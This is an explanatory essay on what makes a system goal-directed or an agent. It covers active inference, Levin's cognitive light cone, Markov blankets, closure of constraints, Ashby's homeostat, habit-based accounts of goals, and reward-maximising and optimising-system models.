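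Representing indifference also takes some care. Suppose the food comes on a red or a blue plate and the modeller gives each colour a preferred probability of 0.5. A plan that always leads to a red plate then has an extra risk of 0.69, so the agent will make an effort to vary the colour. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) avoids this by letting the modeller leave a variable out of the preferences. This is equivalent to making the agent's preferences for that variable match its predictions, so the variable's risk is zero.

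The modeller must also decide whether preferences concern observations or the states that cause them. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives a formula for each. An agent with preferences about observations could be content with a convincing picture of food, while one with preferences about states would have to believe that the food was there.

Ambiguity can outweigh a small difference in risk. Suppose another plan also gives the agent a 0.8 chance of seeing what looks like food, but in fog so thick that it would see the same thing equally often if no food were there. The risk is still 0.04, but the ambiguity is 0.50, so the plan scores 0.54, which is worse than the plan that guarantees food. For the tea drinker, a careful sip is worth taking if she believes it won't scald her, because she learns how hot the tea is.

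The two terms can also lead to the same action. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) analyses a food-seeking agent that must be at a place to know for certain whether it has food. Reducing ambiguity therefore draws the agent toward places where food might be, independently of its preference for eating, and someone watching it approach could not tell which of the two was responsible.

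The agent may sometimes choose a plan that doesn't have the best score. Under a common rule, each plan's probability is proportional to e^(−βG), where β controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. With β = 1, the agent chooses among the first three plans with probabilities of about 43 per cent for the 0.8 plan, 41 per cent for certain food and 16 per cent for the 0.3 plan. With β = 10, it almost never chooses the 0.3 plan, but it still chooses certain food 35 per cent of the time and the 0.8 plan 65 per cent.

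*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) treats several other decision rules, including some from psychology and machine learning, as special cases of this score.

### How far ahead a model reaches

Some plans look good only to an agent that looks far enough ahead. Suppose that going to a nearby bush gives a 0.8 chance of food today but only 0.3 on each of the next two days. Walking to a distant tree gives 0.3 today and 0.8 on each of the next two days. If the agent's preferences are the same as before and it adds up the risk for each day, then

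- looking one day ahead, the bush scores 0.04 and the tree 1.03
- looking two days ahead, both score 1.08
- looking three days ahead, the bush scores 2.11 and the tree 1.12.

Only the agent that looks three days ahead has a reason to prefer the tree.

Beni and Friston separate agents from simpler goal-directed systems by temporal thickness, meaning how far a system's model extends into the past and future. They grant that cooling tea is goal-directed in a basic sense, but the tea has no model of what would happen if it acted differently.

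Evolution has no foresight, although its results are so well adapted that it can seem to. Mayr, who tied goals to programmes, denied that a historical process such as evolution acts purposefully. Beni and Friston later explained the difference between evolution and an agent in terms of free energy. In their account, natural selection reduces surprise by acting on differences among existing organisms, without comparing other ways selection might have turned out. An agent does compare alternative outcomes, and its model includes its own actions as causes of what it will observe.

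Beni and Friston also respond to Levin, who describes goals at every level from cells to societies. They accept that cells building an organ have a goal of some kind, but they think a single cell may lack the depth needed for advanced agency. The line is hard to draw for single cells. A bacterium swims toward sugar by comparing the current concentration with the concentration a moment ago, so it has a short memory, and Levin counts this as a simple form of anticipation. But a rule such as "keep going if things are improving" doesn't require predicting what would happen after a turn.

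Beni and Friston also describe the difference as one between Markovian and non-Markovian processes. A process is Markovian if its future depends only on its present state, not on how it got there. This is a poor dividing line, because whether a process counts as Markovian depends on which variables we include in the description. The tea drinker's behaviour is non-Markovian if we record only her movements, since what she does depends on what she remembers. If we include the state of her brain, her memories and plans are part of the present state. Similarly, the temperature of the tea alone won't predict its cooling if the cup is still absorbing heat.

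A more useful test would be to change what an action leads to and see whether the choice changes. If someone tells the tea drinker that the milk has just boiled, she will not pour it in to cool her tea, although the tea is as hot as before. A machine with the single rule "if the tea is hot, add milk" would pour it anyway. A longer list of rules could cover boiled milk, so the test works best with consequences that the system has not met before.

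Beni and Friston call temporal thickness a measure, but they sort their examples without assigning a depth to any. A measure would also have to distinguish how far ahead a model looks from how much weight it gives distant outcomes. If each day's risk counts half as much as the previous day's, the agent that looks three days ahead scores the bush at 0.82 and the tree at 1.07, so it goes to the bush, as would an agent that looked only one day ahead.

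### The cognitive light cone

Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, instead compares agents by the size of their goals. He proposes a diagram for minds similar to the light cone in physics, which contains the events that a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach. The diagram has time on one axis and distance on the other, with an organism at the centre. The surrounding region of events that the organism can measure and tries to affect is its cognitive light cone, and the edge of this region marks the largest goal it can pursue.

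A tick has a small cone because it senses and acts on what is right next to it and remembers little. A dog remembers much more, but Levin doubts anyone could get a dog to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. People plan decades ahead, and some work for results they will not live to see.

Levin specified in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) that the cone shows the size of a creature's goals, not how far away it can detect things. An astronomer can see a distant galaxy, but the galaxy is outside her cone if she isn't trying to do anything about it. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* also distinguishes the cone from the set of states an agent could physically reach.

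Levin applies the idea to cells. A lone cell maintains its own chemistry, while cells connected in a body maintain organs that are much larger than any cell and outlast most of them. In his view, cancer shrinks the cone. A cell that loses its electrical connections with its neighbours treats the rest of the body as its surroundings, and may help to kill the body within a year. He cites experiments in which changing the voltage of certain cells made pigment cells spread like a cancer in genetically normal tadpoles, and the opposite change prevented human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results support a role for voltage in cancer, but they do not show that the size of a goal has changed, because voltage might affect how cells divide and move without involving any goal.

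Levin called the scheme semi-quantitative and said it needed much more work. Shreesha and Levin later tried to measure a cone in their simulated smiling-face embryos. At each step, they recorded the greatest distance over which one cell dislodged another. In an embryo whose cells shared stress, this distance began at 30 units and fell to zero by step 85. In an embryo whose cells did not share stress, it began at 5 units and fell to zero by step 10. They concluded that sharing stress enlarges the cone.

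This comparison used one embryo of each kind and measured influence, which even a boulder rolling downhill can have on things far away. Shreesha and Levin describe the fall to zero as a shrinking radius of concern, but it fits the amount of work left better than the size of the goal. When the first embryo finished the face, its cells had nothing left to correct, although the face was as large a target as before.

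To follow the definition more closely, an experimenter could disturb something the system might be maintaining, at increasing distances, and find where the system stops correcting it. The experimenter could also block the usual correction to see whether the system tries another, which a boulder does not do. For the time axis, the experimenter could delay the consequence of an action and find the longest delay at which the system still acts to bring about or prevent that consequence.

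The time axis is harder to measure. A young squirrel that buries nuts in its first autumn has never seen a winter. Burying them benefits the squirrel months later, but it may be following an inherited habit, without any goal that far ahead. If it kept burying nuts in the same way even though thieves always emptied its stores, that would be some evidence for the habit.

A single number is unlikely to be enough to describe the cone. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats it as having many dimensions, and points out that a honey bee may navigate over a large area while planning only a short time ahead. There is no obvious way to say whether the bee's cone is larger than that of an animal that stays in a small area but plans a week ahead.

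The cone and temporal thickness can also differ for the same system. A meteorologist's model predicts the weather a week ahead, but she may have no goal for the weather. The cells of a salamander's leg maintain it for years, but nobody has shown that they predict anything that far ahead.

### Where does the agent end?

Levin draws the boundary of an agent around the parts that work together toward a goal. Friston and his colleagues draw it with a statistical tool called a Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for networks of causes. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables. Once we know their values, nothing else in the network helps us predict that variable. In Pearl's networks, the blanket contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

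Suppose that in a doctor's model, smoking damages the lungs and damaged lungs cause coughing. If she knows the state of a patient's lungs, then asking whether he smokes tells her nothing more about the cough. The state of the lungs is therefore the Markov blanket of the cough in this model, even though the lungs are not the cough's physical boundary.

In the free energy literature, a Markov blanket separates a thing from its surroundings. It consists of sensory states, which carry influence inward, and active states, which carry it outward. The inside and the outside are statistically independent given the blanket, so theorists can interpret the inside as holding beliefs about the outside.

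Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the literature confuses these two uses. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket". A scientist can use a model with Pearl blankets to make inferences about an organism, which is different from claiming that the organism itself makes inferences inside a boundary that the mathematics has discovered. They argue that the second claim needs extra philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't supply.

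The paper drew 35 commentaries. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both kinds of blanket are ordinary Markov blankets in different mathematical settings, one for static inference and the other for systems that change randomly over time. It adds that we can use the free energy principle as a tool without claiming that it describes real boundaries. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use a Markov blanket to determine where a mind ends.

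Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but find it too sharp, and propose a continuum from useful fiction to real boundary. Other commentators went further than the original paper. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if we accept Friston blankets, they don't achieve what their supporters want. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that the definition is so flexible that the blanket depends on the observer, and that it neglects the difference between observing the world and intervening in it.

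*One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers critics who doubt that things like candle flames, which constantly exchange their material, have blankets. It cites a proof that as systems gain more variables, the probability of finding a blanket between their parts approaches 1. The proof uses a weaker kind of blanket that lets some influence through. If the proof is right, the principle applies very widely, but having a blanket can't distinguish an organism from a flame.

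Two years after the commentaries, *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) defended the principle against the charge of mistaking the map for the territory. It argues that one can use the principle without making this mistake, though it concedes that someone could make it. Beni and Friston themselves warn against reading features of these models as literal features of an organism, so the dispute has narrowed somewhat.

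Planning by risk and ambiguity does not require a literal Friston blanket. An engineer who builds a robot that scores its plans this way already knows the boundary between the robot and its environment. The criticism matters more if someone uses a blanket to show that a cell or a society is an agent.

### A pendulum that avoids surprise

There is also a worry about the first step of the theory, from persisting to avoiding surprise. Imagine a pendulum in thick syrup that random knocks keep disturbing. If θ is its angle from the vertical, its average motion follows the same kind of equation as the cooling coffee:

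dθ/dt = −kθ

where k is positive. Over a long time, the angles form a bell curve around zero with some standard deviation σ. The surprisal of an angle under this curve is θ²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its slope is θ/σ². The average motion can therefore also be written as

dθ/dt = −kσ² × (slope of surprisal)

The pendulum moves, on average, toward less surprising angles. If σ is 1 degree, swinging back from 3 degrees to 1 reduces its surprisal by 4. But we learn nothing new about the pendulum from this, because we recorded where it spends its time and defined the other angles as surprising.

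Friston could exclude this pendulum because his principle, like Heylighen's definition, concerns systems far from equilibrium, but that would not exclude Bedau's powered pendulum. Beni and Friston have a better reply. They let the principle cover both the pendulum and the cooling tea, and reserve agency for systems that plan. However, Friston had written in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) that self-organising particles in general "appear to minimise expected free energy", the quantity used to score plans. So a good fit to that formula doesn't show that a system plans either. For Beni and Friston, an agent differs from other systems because its own model represents its actions as minimising expected free energy. Showing this requires evidence about what is inside the system.

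The principle gives little help in finding that evidence. Spector and Graham (2022) object that it does not identify the variables, large or small, that we would need to understand how a brain works. Researchers can test a particular active inference model, because it specifies its variables and can make wrong predictions. A failed prediction would count against that model but not against the principle.

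The pendulum example also shows that much depends on where the preferences come from. If a system prefers whatever it usually encounters, an animal that finds food on three days in ten has a preferred probability of 0.3 for finding food. The plan with a 0.3 chance of food, which scored worst before, now has zero risk, and a plan that makes food certain has a risk of 1.20. A defender of this approach can answer that animals fed so rarely tend to die, so the preferences should come from the long record of those that survived. The animal's goal then depends on its ancestors' history, and somebody has to decide how far back to look.

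## What makes a goal the system's own?

If an animal's preferences come from what kept its ancestors alive, survival gives it a standard that a thermostat lacks. A homeowner sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, and it would work just as well at 12. Nobody chooses a temperature for a bacterium, but it dies if it gets too hot. Several writers conclude that a goal is a system's own when it helps keep that system in existence.

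### Staying within limits

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as its body temperature and blood sugar. He thought an animal could protect them by changing its behaviour at random whenever one went out of range, and keeping whichever behaviour brought it back.

In 1948 Ashby finished a machine that worked this way, the homeostat. It had four units, each with a magnet that swung like a compass needle, and the position of each needle controlled currents that pushed on the others. If a needle swung too far, a rotary switch moved to the next of 25 settings and changed how the currents acted on it. He had taken the settings from a table of random numbers, so nothing in the switch indicated which one would help. The four switches together allowed 390,625 combinations.

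Two needles are enough to show why this works. Let x and y be their distances from the centre:

dx/dt = −x + ay

dy/dt = −y + bx

If a and b are both 2, needles that start at x = y = 1 keep moving outward. If a is 2 and b is −2, x² + y² shrinks at a rate of twice its current value, so both needles return to the centre. If a switch picks 2 or −2 at random for each, the signs differ half the time and the needles are then stable, so the machine takes two draws on average to reach stability. The chance that it is still unstable after ten draws is about one in a thousand. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the needles swung out until the switches reached a combination that steadied them again.

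Random search is impractical for large systems if every part has to be right at once. With 100 parts, each with an even chance of being right, the search takes about 10³⁰ draws on average. If each part can keep its setting once it is right, the search takes only about eight rounds on average. Ashby concluded that large adaptive systems need parts that can settle more or less separately.

The homeostat found its own way of keeping its needles in range, but Ashby chose the range. A needle stuck at the end of its travel would not have destroyed the machine, but an animal whose temperature stays out of range soon stops regulating anything. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, object that the cybernetic definition of a goal leaves out this difference. Cybernetics defines a goal as the range within which a mechanism holds a variable, whether a designer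 set that range or the system must stay within it to exist.

### Parts that rebuild one another

Mossio and Bich look for the difference in how a living thing is made. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes from drifting away, and some of those enzymes make the fats that renew the membrane. The membrane and the enzymes are both constraints. The enzymes speed up reactions without being consumed, and the membrane limits where molecules can go. Each lasts long enough to do its work but eventually wears out, and the other helps replace it. Mossio and Bich call this closure of constraints.

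The constraints also make the work of rebuilding possible. In a steam engine, the cylinder and piston channel the expansion of hot gas so that it does work instead of spreading out. Unlike the engine, a cell uses some of the energy its constraints channel to rebuild those constraints. It still needs food from outside, so closure does not mean the cell is sealed off.

A circle of causes isn't enough to make a goal the system's own. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and water evaporates from the lakes and forms clouds that bring more rain. But the water cycle did not make the slope of the ground, which constrains where the rivers run. Rivers do dig their beds, but Mossio and Bich reply that the cycle would exist even if they didn't. In a cell, by contrast, the constraints depend on the cycle they channel.

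Some accounts identify the goal of a self-maintaining system with the conditions of its own existence. This gives the system a standard of success, because it must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. A part's function is what it contributes to the whole, so the heart's function is to pump blood because the body that maintains the heart needs the circulation. Causes still precede their effects, since today's heartbeat helps maintain the tissue that will beat tomorrow.

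Mossio and Bich object to the etiological view of functions on the grounds that natural selection presupposes organisms that can survive and reproduce. Their point is a good reason to study how organisms maintain themselves, but an etiologist can accept it and still say that selection explains why animals have hearts in the first place.

### Two chemical models

Cells are too complicated to show how closure might begin, so in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen start from networks of reactions. As in CLEA, an organization is a network that makes no new kinds of substance and replaces what it uses up.

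Suppose molecule A helps turn food into B, and B helps turn food into A. Both break down over time, and food keeps flowing in. Food, A and B together form an organization. Food and A alone do not, because they produce B. So if somebody removes all the B, the network makes more. If somebody removes A as well, the food that is left is also an organization, and the network cannot restore A and B from it.

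The list of ingredients doesn't show how much of each the network needs. For that, let x and y be the amounts of A and B, and suppose that a molecule can be built only when two of the other kind act together:

dx/dt = 2.5y²/(1 + y²) − x

dy/dt = 2.5x²/(1 + x²) − y

The first term in each line is production, which levels off when there is plenty of the helper, and the second is breakdown. The system can stay at x = y = 2. If somebody removes all of A, B rebuilds it and both return to 2. But if both amounts fall below 0.5, they dwindle to nothing. The number 2.5 depends on the food supply, and if that number drops below 2, the network dies out from any starting point.

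Busseniers and colleagues define perturbations, actions and goals as changes in such networks, and look for reactions that work as negative feedback and reference levels. They present a step-by-step scenario for how goals could have arisen, with worked examples but no experiments. The equations apply to any two things that need each other, so they cannot show whether A and B are constraints, as in a cell, or stages of a cycle, like rain and rivers.

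The network also has a practical weakness, because nothing holds its molecules together. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a hypothetical system, the autogen, that addresses this problem. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) use its logic to distinguish terminal processes from target-directed ones. A terminal process runs until it can go no further, as when sugar spreads through tea until the concentration is even. A target-directed process reaches a state that depends on the system's internal organisation.

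The autogen combines two processes, each of which would end itself if it ran alone. In one, two catalysts help to make each other until they run out of raw material or drift apart. In the other, molecules assemble into closed shells, like the coats of some viruses, until no loose shell molecules remain nearby. Deacon links the two by supposing that catalysis produces the shell molecules as a by-product. Shells then tend to form where the catalysts are most active, and often enclose some of them. Inside a shell, catalysis soon stops, but the catalysts stay together. If the shell breaks where there is fresh raw material, catalysis resumes and produces new shell molecules, which form another closed shell.

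Each process therefore supplies what limits the other. Catalysis provides the material for the shell, and the shell stops the catalysis before the catalysts disperse. The system tends to restore this relation even as its molecules change. Deacon and García-Valdecasas conclude that the system is directed toward a target without any influence from the future.

It is strange, though, to say that a closed autogen has a goal. It is inert and uses no energy, so for most of its existence it does not meet Heylighen's condition of being far from equilibrium. Deacon could compare it to a dormant seed, whose goals, if it has any, consist in what it would do in better conditions.

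### A web of habits

Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea of self-maintenance from chemistry to behaviour. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that deepens it. Each repetition makes the nerves, muscles and surroundings that support a habit better suited to it. They consider a single habit more like a parasite than a person. But many habits that depend on one another can form an identity, whose conditions for survival differ from the body's.

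On this account, an agent's most general goal is to keep that whole organisation going, and more specific goals are nested under it. Barandiaran and Rama call goals second-order constraints because habits limit how someone moves, and a goal shapes which habits she uses and how she combines them. The goal is therefore distinct from the habits that serve it. Someone who wants a drink may satisfy that goal by opening the fridge or by going to a café.

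Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. He needs both, and can get each in several ways. He tries the fridge, the pantry and a shop before he finds ginger ale in a café, then looks for the glass in a cabinet and by the sink. If every way of getting ginger ale had failed, the higher goal of having it in that glass would have failed too, and he would have had to find another way to feel at home at the party. They draw this as a hierarchy, but think real goals overlap and conflict too much to fit one.

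They set three requirements for behaviour to have a goal in this sense.

1. Initiation: the goal must begin to shape the behaviour. A man who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking down the street to find it, but he does bend down to pick it up. The goal can take hold gradually, and the cause need not be entirely inside him.
2. Modulated execution: the agent can correct for small disturbances, such as wind, and change strategy if something blocks the way.
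3. Meaningful termination: success or failure must make a difference to what happens next. After success, the agent moves on. After failure, it adjusts its attempt, tries another method or gives up and turns to something that makes sense in light of its other goals.

Most of these alternative actions never have to happen. A guest who finds ginger ale in the fridge at once doesn't go to the shop, but he would have if the fridge had been empty. The third requirement also separates repetition that serves a goal, such as knocking several times on a door, from blind repetition, such as a faulty washing machine running the same programme over and over.

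They also count some compulsive behaviour as blind, such as checking a locked door again and again without learning anything new. This seems hasty, because the person may be trying to feel safe and failing. Each check would then have a goal, even though it doesn't achieve it.

### The toy under the wrong cover

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on the A-not-B error, which Jean Piaget described. An adult hides a toy at place A while an infant of 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds of this, the adult hides the toy at place B, again in full view. If the infant has to wait a few seconds before searching, it often goes to A. Infants usually stop making this error at around 12 months. The error is more likely after more searches at A and, up to a point, after a longer delay. Older infants need a longer delay to make the error, about 3 seconds at 8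 months and 5 seconds at 10 months.

The infant seems to be pulled toward A by the movement it has just practised and toward B by its memory of where the toy went. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pull toward B starts at 6 and halves every 2 seconds, and that each search at A adds 0.75 to the pull toward A. After three searches, the pull toward A is 2.25. If the infant may reach after 2 seconds, the pull toward B is 3 and the infant goes to B. After 3 seconds, the pull toward B is about 2.1 and the infant wrongly goes to A. After six searches, a delay of one second is enough to produce the error. This simple version doesn't explain why the error disappears at very long delays.

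Other experiments suggest that the infant has learned a movement as well as a place. In one, infants who had reached to the left for A were moved to the opposite side of the table, so B was now on their left. They reached left again and found the toy. Infants also do better if they stand for the B trials after sitting for the A trials, and they make few errors when they only have to look.

Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the infant has a goal but fails to coordinate its means. It may look at B while its body moves toward A. The infant meets the second requirement at least in part, because it changes course if somebody moves box A while the infant is heading for it. After a failed search it looks more at the people around it, which suggests that it expected to find the toy. Barandiaran and Rama found almost no published records of whether infants then go straight on to B, and rely on experimenters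 who told them privately that some do.

This account explains error better than one that calls every end state a goal. An infant with its hand in the wrong box has reached a stable state and still failed, because finding the toy would have ended the search. But the explanation uses only practice, memory and the wish for the toy. The experiments don't test whether finding the toy helps to maintain the infant's web of habits, and that contribution is supposed to make the goal the infant's own.

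### Four conditions that can come apart

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think that the literature runs together four properties that researchers should test separately.

| Property | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerate the constraints it depends on, while taking in matter and energy |
| Goal-directedness | Favour changes that keep it viable, and compensate for disturbances |
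| Agency | Use an internal organisation that it maintains itself to act in light of possible futures |
| Open-endedness | Change what it can sense, what it can do and what counts as success |

They arrange the four properties in a sequence, where goal-directedness builds on autonomy and agency builds on both, but they deny that the properties evolved in that order. Some systems have one property but lack another that might seem to go with it. For example, chemists have made polymer bubbles that grow and multiply, but López-Díaz and Gershenson see no good evidence that the bubbles anticipate anything. A virus evolves, but relies on a host cell to rebuild it.

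Time matters to their account because parts wear out at different rates. A diagram can show an enzyme and a membrane supporting each other without showing that each has to be replaced before it stops working. Such a system carries traces of its past into its future. They argue that this gives it a primitive kind of anticipation, which becomes agency when the system uses it to change how it deals with its surroundings before a problem occurs. This threshold for agency is probably lower than Beni and Friston's, which requires a model for comparing the results of different actions.

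They propose several measures, one of which concerns the parts that turn signals into effects, such as a bacterium's receptors. Each part gets a weight for its importance to survival. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to parts that the system maintains itself and that affect its behaviour. If three parts have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and only the first two qualify, the score is 0.8. An ordinary thermostat scores 0 because its sensor came from a factory.

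Researchers testing for anticipation would need two results. Adding one of the system's internal variables to a model should improve the model's predictions of the system's future viability, and disrupting that variable should make the system worse at acting to protect its viability. Both are needed because the improved predictions could be a coincidence, while the disruption could have damaged an ordinary feedback loop.

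López-Díaz and Gershenson stress that all this is preliminary. The scores depend on where researchers draw the system's boundary and which timescale they choose. López-Díaz and Gershenson also say that the measures would be too permissive if the polymer bubbles scored as strong agents. This standard risks circularity, because if researchers adjust the measures until the bubbles score low, the low score can't also be evidence that the bubbles lack agency.

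### Flames, smokers and salmon

A candle flame seems to maintain itself. It keeps the wick hot enough to burn, melts and vaporises its own fuel, and draws in fresh air as the hot gas rises. A hurricane likewise draws in the warm, moist air that drives it. Mossio and Bich report that researchers disagree about such cases. Some say the flame helps produce the conditions it depends on, while others say the wax, the air and gravity are enough to explain what it does.

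Mossio and Bich accept that, if the first group is right, flames are teleological, but only minimally. A flame has a single constraint, its overall pattern, and no separate parts that rebuild one another, so its parts have no functions. López-Díaz and Gershenson exclude flames from autonomy altogether. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, whose description of the candle Mossio and Bich quote, offers a more practical distinction. A flame can maintain itself in only one way, while some systems can switch to another when conditions change. For example, a bacterium that is running out of sugar can change direction, while a flame that is running out of wax just burns the rest and goes out.

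People pose the opposite problem, because they have goals that do not keep them alive. A hunger striker may starve for a cause, and a smoker looking for a cigarette raised a similar problem for Bedau's account of goals as beneficial. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that people maintain an identity made of habits, which can conflict with the needs of the body. The hunger striker protects her political life at the expense of her health, and the smoker keeps up a habit that is tied to his morning coffee and his breaks with colleagues.

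This answer is plausible for the hunger striker, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Nearly every habit supports some part of who a person is. If an addiction threatens the rest of someone's life, Barandiaran and Rama could instead treat it as a parasite on that person's other habits. They give no measure for distinguishing a parasite from a part of the person.

Pacific salmon are a harder case still because they die after spawning, so the journey to their home stream ends the life of the animal that makes it. An etiologist can simply say that earlier salmon that made the journey left more offspring. Mossio and two colleagues have argued elsewhere that parents and offspring can count as one self-maintaining system, which would let the journey contribute to that system. But Mossio and Bich criticize evolutionary accounts for attributing goals to lineages instead of individual organisms,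 and this reply moves partway toward doing the same.

### Does the goal make a difference?

None of these replies meets Froese's demand that a goal make a difference in its own right. He and his colleagues call this the participation criterion, and they require the difference to be measurable in the system's physical processes.

Closure passes a weak version of this test. Two bacteria could swim toward sugar in the same way, even though one renews its own receptors and a technician keeps replacing the other's. Someone watching them swim for an hour couldn't tell them apart. But if the technician stopped, the second one's receptors would wear out and it could no longer find the sugar. This difference is easy to measure, and López-Díaz and Gershenson propose similar experiments, in which researchers interrupt a constraint and see whether the system restores it.

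A sceptic would say that the experiment measures repair. The first bacterium has machinery for making receptors, and someone with a complete list of its reactions could predict the result without mentioning a goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson reply that the organisation is not an extra force but explains why those reactions exist and persist. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that closure explains nothing. If Froese's criterion demands an effect of purpose beyond the effects of the organisation, however, the reply doesn't satisfy it, and it is not clear what experiment could show such an effect.

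Barandiaran and Rama suggest pink noise, in which slower fluctuations are stronger, as a signature of goal-directed behaviour. They expect it because goals at many levels and timescales influence one another. Researchers have reported pink noise in human performance, but electronic components produce it too, so it is at best one sign to look for alongside others.

### Machines that do not maintain themselves

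On all these views, most machines have goals that are not their own. Barandiaran and Rama allow that an artefact can be goal-directed, but the goal comes from its designer or user. A robot that stops after finishing a job may just have reached the end of its instructions, and the robot is unaffected if the job went badly. Mossio and Bich say that a knife's goal is to cut, not to keep itself in existence.

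Calling a machine's goal borrowed describes where the goal comes from, not how well the machine pursues it. A heat-seeking missile destroys itself when it hits an aircraft, but it follows the aircraft just as closely whether or not the goal is its own. Knowing that a machine's goal is borrowed therefore does little to help predict what the machine will do.

A robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low comes slightly closer to having a goal of its own. It acts to keep itself running, and its battery level works like one of Ashby's essential variables. But it doesn't rebuild its battery, motor or sensors, and if it runs down in a corridor, somebody can recharge it the next day. A cell that goes without energy for long falls apart, and giving it food afterwards won't bring it back.

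None of the views limits goals to living matter in principle. López-Díaz and Gershenson say explicitly that a synthetic system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints and anticipated in the right way. They judge that a trained large language model (a program that predicts text) does not qualify by itself, because it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, its energy supply or the standards by which it succeeds. It could become part of a larger system that does maintain these things, but then the larger system would be the agent.

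A machine's activity can contribute to its survival through people, which makes the line less clear. If customers pay for what a program produces, some of the money may buy the electricity and replacement parts that keep it running. Similarly, the owner of a good kitchen knife sharpens it because it cuts well. López-Díaz and Gershenson would look for closure in the whole arrangement of program, company and customers, and would want evidence that the arrangement regenerates its own constraints before calling it an agent. Without that evidence, the goal most likely belongs to the people involved.

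## How do these accounts compare with models of agents that maximise reward or utility?

The people who build a robot may give it its goal, but they still have to predict what it will do. Economists and AI researchers usually use the standard agent model, which takes the goal as given and represents it as a number that the agent maximises.

### Choosing the action with the highest expected reward

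In the standard model, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. The idea goes back to the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944.

The simplest version has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward R(s) for being in state s. At time t, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

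R(sₜ₊₁) + R(sₜ₊₂) + … + R(s_T)

where T is the last step. If there is no last step, the sum can be infinite, so modellers multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state and time. The best policy does at least as well as any other from every state at every time. One way to find it is backward induction, which starts with the last decision. Suppose a traveller gets a reward of 1 for reaching a village by evening. She has a 60 per cent chance of getting there in time if she walks. She can also take a bus to a junction, where a second bus leaves from either the north stop or the south stop, with equal probability. She can see which stop it is when she arrives. Her last decision is which stop to go to, and if she goes to the one with the bus, she is certain to reach the village in time. Taking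 the first bus therefore has an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for walking, so she should take the bus.

The model places the agent outside the environment. The traveller's policy is not one of the states, so nothing that happens on the journey can damage it or change what she wants. A real traveller may become unable to follow her policy, for example because she falls asleep on the bus.

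### Optimising systems without an agent

Alex Flint, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), proposed a definition that doesn't use this division. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a broad basin of attraction to a smaller set of target configurations, despite perturbations along the way. The system includes both what is being optimised and the optimiser, if there is one.

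Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It looks for the x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible by repeatedly moving a little way down the slope of that function:

new x = x − s × 4x(x² − 2)

Here s sets the size of the steps. With s = 0.05 and a first guess of 1, x moves to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410 as it approaches 1.414. If somebody overwrites x with 0.5 while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer, but later. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody overwrote a number they were using.

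The program's basin has edges, like any other, although Flint says that the first guess can be any number. The function (x² − 2)² is also zero at −1.414. With a step size of s = 0.05, overwriting x with 3 sends it to −1.2 and then on to −1.414, while overwriting it with 4 sends it to −7.2, after which it swings back and forth ever more widely.

Flint also considers a bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had used against earlier definitions. Some definitions would count the cap as an optimiser because it keeps water in a bottle, and there are far fewer ways for the water to be inside the bottle than anywhere at all. Flint's definition excludes the cap because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. The water also doesn't go back in if somebody takes out a drop.

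A tree qualifies as an optimising system because it grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and many trees will grow a new trunk if somebody cuts down the old one. But we can't divide the tree into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Every cell has a copy of the DNA, and the DNA can do nothing without the cells and the sap, so it isn't a separate optimiser. When a robot moves a vase across a room, we can tell the robot from the vase. If somebody moves the vase, the robot fetches it, but cutting one wire in the robot may end the whole process.

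Flint also asks whether a tiny change can give a system a new target without making it less reliable. For the robot, altering a few memory cells might be enough. Changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells. This resembles the test of turning a thermostat's dial and changing nothing else.

Flint's definition is broader than Heylighen's because it has no energy condition. Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimising system, since it still rolls to the bottom after a push but can't get past a wall in its path. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the wall, so the ball and the robot together form a stronger optimising system.

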